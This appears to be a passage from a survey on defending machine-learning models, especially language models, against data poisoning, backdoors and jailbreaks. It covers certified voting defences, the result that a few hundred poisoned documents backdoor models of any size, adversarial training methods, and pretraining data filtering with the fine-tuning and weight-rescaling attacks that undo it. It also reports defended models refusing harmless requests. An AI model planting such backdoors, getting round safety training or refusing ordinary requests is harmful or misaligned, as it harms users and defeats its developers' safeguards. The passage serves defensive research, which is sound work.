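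### Certificates from a vote

A defender can also limit how much of the model each poisoned example can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example can't move the others. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

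Suppose there are 50 classifiers, and for one test image 30 vote "horse", 11 vote "deer" and nine vote for other classes. "Horse" leads by 19. If the attacker inserts nine poisoned examples, at most nine classifiers can switch from "horse" to "deer", and "horse" still wins by 21 to 20. With ten, "deer" could win by 21 to 20. In general, a lead of 2k + 1 votes survives k insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the lead of 19 is guaranteed to survive only four alterations.

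Unlike a filter, the guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like. The table shows how many insertions or deletions the method provably tolerates for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

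More classifiers allow a larger lead, but each learns from fewer examples. With 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each gets about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time. Nine poisoned images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far below the 0.3% poisoned in the adaptive backdoor attacks or the 1% that Geiping and colleagues usually used.

The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 classifiers, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.02% clean accuracy.

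Voting certificates also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained without poisoned examples (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). A later version of the voting method, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), obtains larger certificates by using each example in several classifiers in a structured way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible, so there may be little room for a fundamentally better design.

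### A few hundred documents in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, and researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of it. That would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. The attack planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

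The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

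The number probably isn't universal. The experiments covered a few simple behaviours, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes scaling that differs between regimes.

Because the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the share a filter must catch depends on how many the attacker can plant. A filter that catches 60% leaves 100 of 250 planted documents, which was too few in these experiments, but 400 of 1,000, which is more than enough.

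The poisoned documents are also a tiny share of the training data. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the largest model's training set would contain roughly 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could discard them all without losing much data, but could not check them all by hand. Filters that depend on statistical patterns may also work poorly, since the image backdoors of Qi and colleagues became easier to find only when there were more poisoned images.

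Voting doesn't scale to this problem either, because tolerating 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 separately trained models.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that existing filters miss much of the poison in text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* traces planted web text through crawling, extraction and quality filtering, and concludes that attackers can poison pretraining data this way. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, so filters for harmful or low-quality text would not have caught them.

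*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that survived data-level defences even when the defender knew the attacker's exact method and target. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its filter for captioned image datasets suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations without information about how much of the data was poisoned. However, the filter can remove harmless examples from a clean dataset, and adaptive attacks remain a limitation.

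Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor that gets past the filters. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor which made a model switch from English to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive.

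## Language models: adversarial training and filtered pretraining data

An attacker who can't plant text in a language model's training data can still attack the finished model. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training trains the model to keep refusing when a prompt has been altered to get around its refusals. A data-centric alternative is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the text the model first learns from, so that attackers can extract less of it.

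### What changes from images

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes used for images, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to withstand optimised attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. A robustness figure for a language model therefore applies only to the attacks tested, not to every change within a set limit.

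Chatbots also fail differently from image classifiers, by giving any of countless possible harmful answers rather than a wrong label. Researchers usually have another model judge the answers, then report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. As with images, a better attack might reveal more failures. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so evaluators also need to count how many harmless requests each model answers.

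Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training had consistently undone earlier safeguards. Resistance to such retraining is called tamper resistance, and image classifiers are rarely tested for it.

### Attacking embeddings instead of words

The first adversarial training method to make language models clearly more robust, R2D2 (2024), searched for strings that made the model comply when added to a harmful request. The search was slow because text can't change gradually. But a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can change by any amount.

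Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore attacked the embeddings, using ten gradient steps within an ℓ2 budget. Most of the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any real text. Their method, CAT, took about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. In simplified form, it minimises

L = −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | u)

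Here x is a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. The last term uses an ordinary request u to keep the model useful.

Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 50%. The first two terms add up to 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, the sum falls to −4.50. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 1% to one in a million would lower the sum by another 9.2, although the model already refuses. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models stopped answering harmless requests when training reduced the harmful-answer term too far, so they limited how much that term could contribute.

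They also tested CAPO, which compares the probability of each answer with its probability under the original model. This discourages large changes from the original model and means training doesn't need to include ordinary requests. The table gives percentages before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Success of optimised text strings | Success of rewriting by another model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
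|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 54.3 → 50.7 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 69.4 → 67.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 69.4 → 67.2 |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected against attacks written in real text, but much less reliably when another language model rewrote the request. The attacks during training were essential, since the same preference training without them changed the success rate of optimised strings by at most 2.5 percentage points. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 9%.

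General-knowledge scores fell only slightly, but they can miss a loss of usefulness, because evaluators normally run MMLU without the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse far more often with it. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests and refused even "Tell me a story". Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that it had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. It often answered the same requests when they were worded politely, whether or not they were harmful.

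Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbations deeper in the network, to the activations passed between layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might elicit unwanted behaviour that changes to the prompt would not. They perturbed the embeddings and the activations at four layers, and trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests despite both.

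Latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced the success rate of the most successful of six attacks, which supplies the opening words of the answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training reduced it to 13.5% with a ninth of the computation. LAT lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but these resembled the harmful ones only in style, and a later test with harder harmless requests gave a much worse result.

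### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues re-tested these methods in *MixAT* (2025) and counted a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeded on it, as AutoAttack does for images. They also proposed a method, MixAT, which rewords a harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. A variant that takes more compute adds some optimised text strings.

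Hu and colleagues then tested the methods with a new attack, which uses a language model to write natural-sounding prompts that could plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. They measured compliance on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect excessive refusal.

| Training | Any attack succeeds, Dékány and colleagues | Compliance | Any attack succeeds, Hu and colleagues | Compliance |
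|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 90% | 98.0% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 40% | 63.6% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 15% | 47.6% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT (Hu and colleagues' method) | – | – | 36% | 46.4% |

The two teams used different requests and judges, and clearly scored compliance differently, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But MixAT's apparent robustness mostly disappeared under an attack unlike those in its training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate rose from 5% in the first test to 75% in the second. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve other defences had the same effect.

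All of these methods made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Under the first team's scoring, MixAT with optimised strings halved Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmless requests, while MMLU fell only from 60.8% to 58.5%. A benchmark score for the quality of conversational answers also fell, from 73.3 to 55.2. MixAT without the strings takes little compute to apply, about five hours on two high-end processors for a model with 32 billion parameters.

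In one experiment, Dékány and colleagues turned MixAT into a purely data-based defence by generating all its attacks in advance against the original model and training on that fixed set. The share of requests broken by at least one attack roughly doubled on both models tested. Zephyr-7B went from 12.5% to 25%, and Llama-3-8B, which started at 25%, reached 52.5%. As with images, the defence works much better when the attacks are recomputed against the current model during training.

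The choice of starting prompts also matters. Hu and colleagues argue that a small fixed set of harmful requests covers too little of natural language, partly because robust learning needs many examples, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian data. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might precede a given harmful answer. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and applied embedding attacks to them during training.

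Training on better data and training on recomputed attacks protected against different attacks. Training on the generated prompts without embedding attacks reduced the new attack's success rate from 98% to 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time. CAT stopped the random variations completely but failed against 88% of the new attacks. Only the combination of the two methods reduced the overall success rate to 36%.

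The 36% is probably optimistic, because the strongest attack in the test generates its prompts the same way as DAT's training data. The other defences had never seen such prompts. A fairer test would use a kind of attack that none of the methods had trained on.

Theory gives some reason to expect that adversarial training partly generalises to attacks not used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that training against added strings of one length can protect against strings of roughly the square of that length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified transformers to explain why perturbing embeddings during training helps against attacks in ordinary text. Neither result covers every way of rewording a request.

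### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Adversarial training leaves the model's knowledge largely in place, so someone who gets past the refusals can still use it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. They removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of less dangerous questions on related topics.

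Their filter worked in up to two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers on the unwanted topics, giving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training set, which cleared about 92% of pretraining documents.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

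The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a mixed test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strong filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised material. Even when both stages screened all the data, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

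Random guessing scores 25% on both dangerous-knowledge tests in the table. In the completion test, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options for clues.

| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
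| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

Filtering brought the completion scores down to chance. The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, although the team had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. That gap may reflect a mix of guesswork and real knowledge.

General ability changed little. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by nearly two. Almost all of that rise came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

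Filtering could reduce performance more in other settings. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) studied filters that select for quality and found that, with enough computation, using no filter worked best. The result doesn't concern safety, but it suggests that developers with plenty of computation and limited data may end up with a worse model if they discard text.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

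O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the WMDP-Bio papers for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens over about 9,300 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only by later safety training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that safety training but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

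The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP question sets and data reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is weaker if an attacker can find suitable material among the public papers that the developer's filter removed from the training data.

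*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the result using the same models. A transformer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier words to attend to. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product and every answer the same, but changes how fast the model learns.

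The product of one query and one key shows why. If both are 1, a gradient step with a small step size s changes each by s, so their product changes by about 2s. If the query is 8 and the key is 1/8, the product is still 1, but the key's gradient is 8. The same step size then changes the key by 8s and the product by about 64s, which is 32 times as much.

Rosati and colleagues trained the models for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio and measured accuracy on both the training questions and unseen ones.

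| Model | Training questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights happened to be scaled, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on questions it had trained on, but closed only about 60% of the gap on unseen questions, which are the better test of knowledge. The remaining gap of six points could be due to chance, since there were only three runs per model. The attack was also about thirty times shorter than the original and used plain gradient descent, and other optimisers may respond differently to rescaling.

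An attacker could also undo the rescaling that slowed the unfiltered model, so the rescaling is not a defence. But the experiment shows that a tamper-resistance test should include this preparation, which takes little compute, much as a test of an image defence should include an adaptive attack. Rosati and colleagues also constructed a simple model that contains no information about the target labels and still recovers the behaviour in one step, so removing information can't guarantee slow recovery by itself.

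### Filtering tokens and suppressing knowledge during training

Discarding whole documents also discards their harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. They estimate that, with token filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine.

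That figure doesn't mean an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 100,000 tokens, and one trained with token filtering needed 230,000.

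These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies set different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which may not help it answer a specific question about a virus. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller, and medicine is a much broader subject. Their results still suggest that resistance depends heavily on what the attacker wants to recover.

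Glarou and Jaggi's own method trains on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. This advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. The loss on general text was nearly unchanged.

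Both kinds of filtering damaged neighbouring knowledge. In the largest models, loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 1.01 with token filtering and 0.59 with the new method. The token filter was stricter at this size, so the comparison doesn't show that token filtering is generally worse for biology.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the unwanted text in the training data but alters the gradients to concentrate what the model learns from it in one part of the network, which the developer can then disable. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Such methods may be useful where labels are unreliable, because the model learns as usual from any unwanted document that a filter misses.

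Developers have published little about the filters they use. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and defers filters for specific harms to future models. It therefore gives no evidence on whether filtering out dangerous science works in a commercial model.

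### What a model knows and what it is willing to do

Filtering seems to work for specific facts but not for general behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), developers scored pretraining text for harmfulness and rewrote some of the harmful material to explain its dangers. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of the resulting models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful use. Earlier work found that models trained without toxic text could be easier to jailbreak after safety training.

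O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a detailed fact about a pathogen appears in few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular document, and a model may need some exposure to harmful text to recognise what it should refuse. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it with a controlled experiment that filters both facts and behaviour from the same training set.

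Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, and they might do similarly well if they could search the web. A person could find the same material directly with a search tool, which limits the added danger, but a capable model could still help them understand and apply it.

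Safety training after pretraining can cover this gap. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activations it used to, alone and with latent adversarial training. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also improved its resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on internal activations, without clearly weakening the protection from filtering.

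No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning undid the training against using the information, and the prompt supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Adding false information about the unwanted topics to the training text gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests.

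The two defences also suit different developers. Adversarial training takes hours and works on a model that already exists. Filtering requires little computation, but a developer has to do it before pretraining and must train the model again to fix a mistake in the filter. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology while everyone else used the same filtered model without it.
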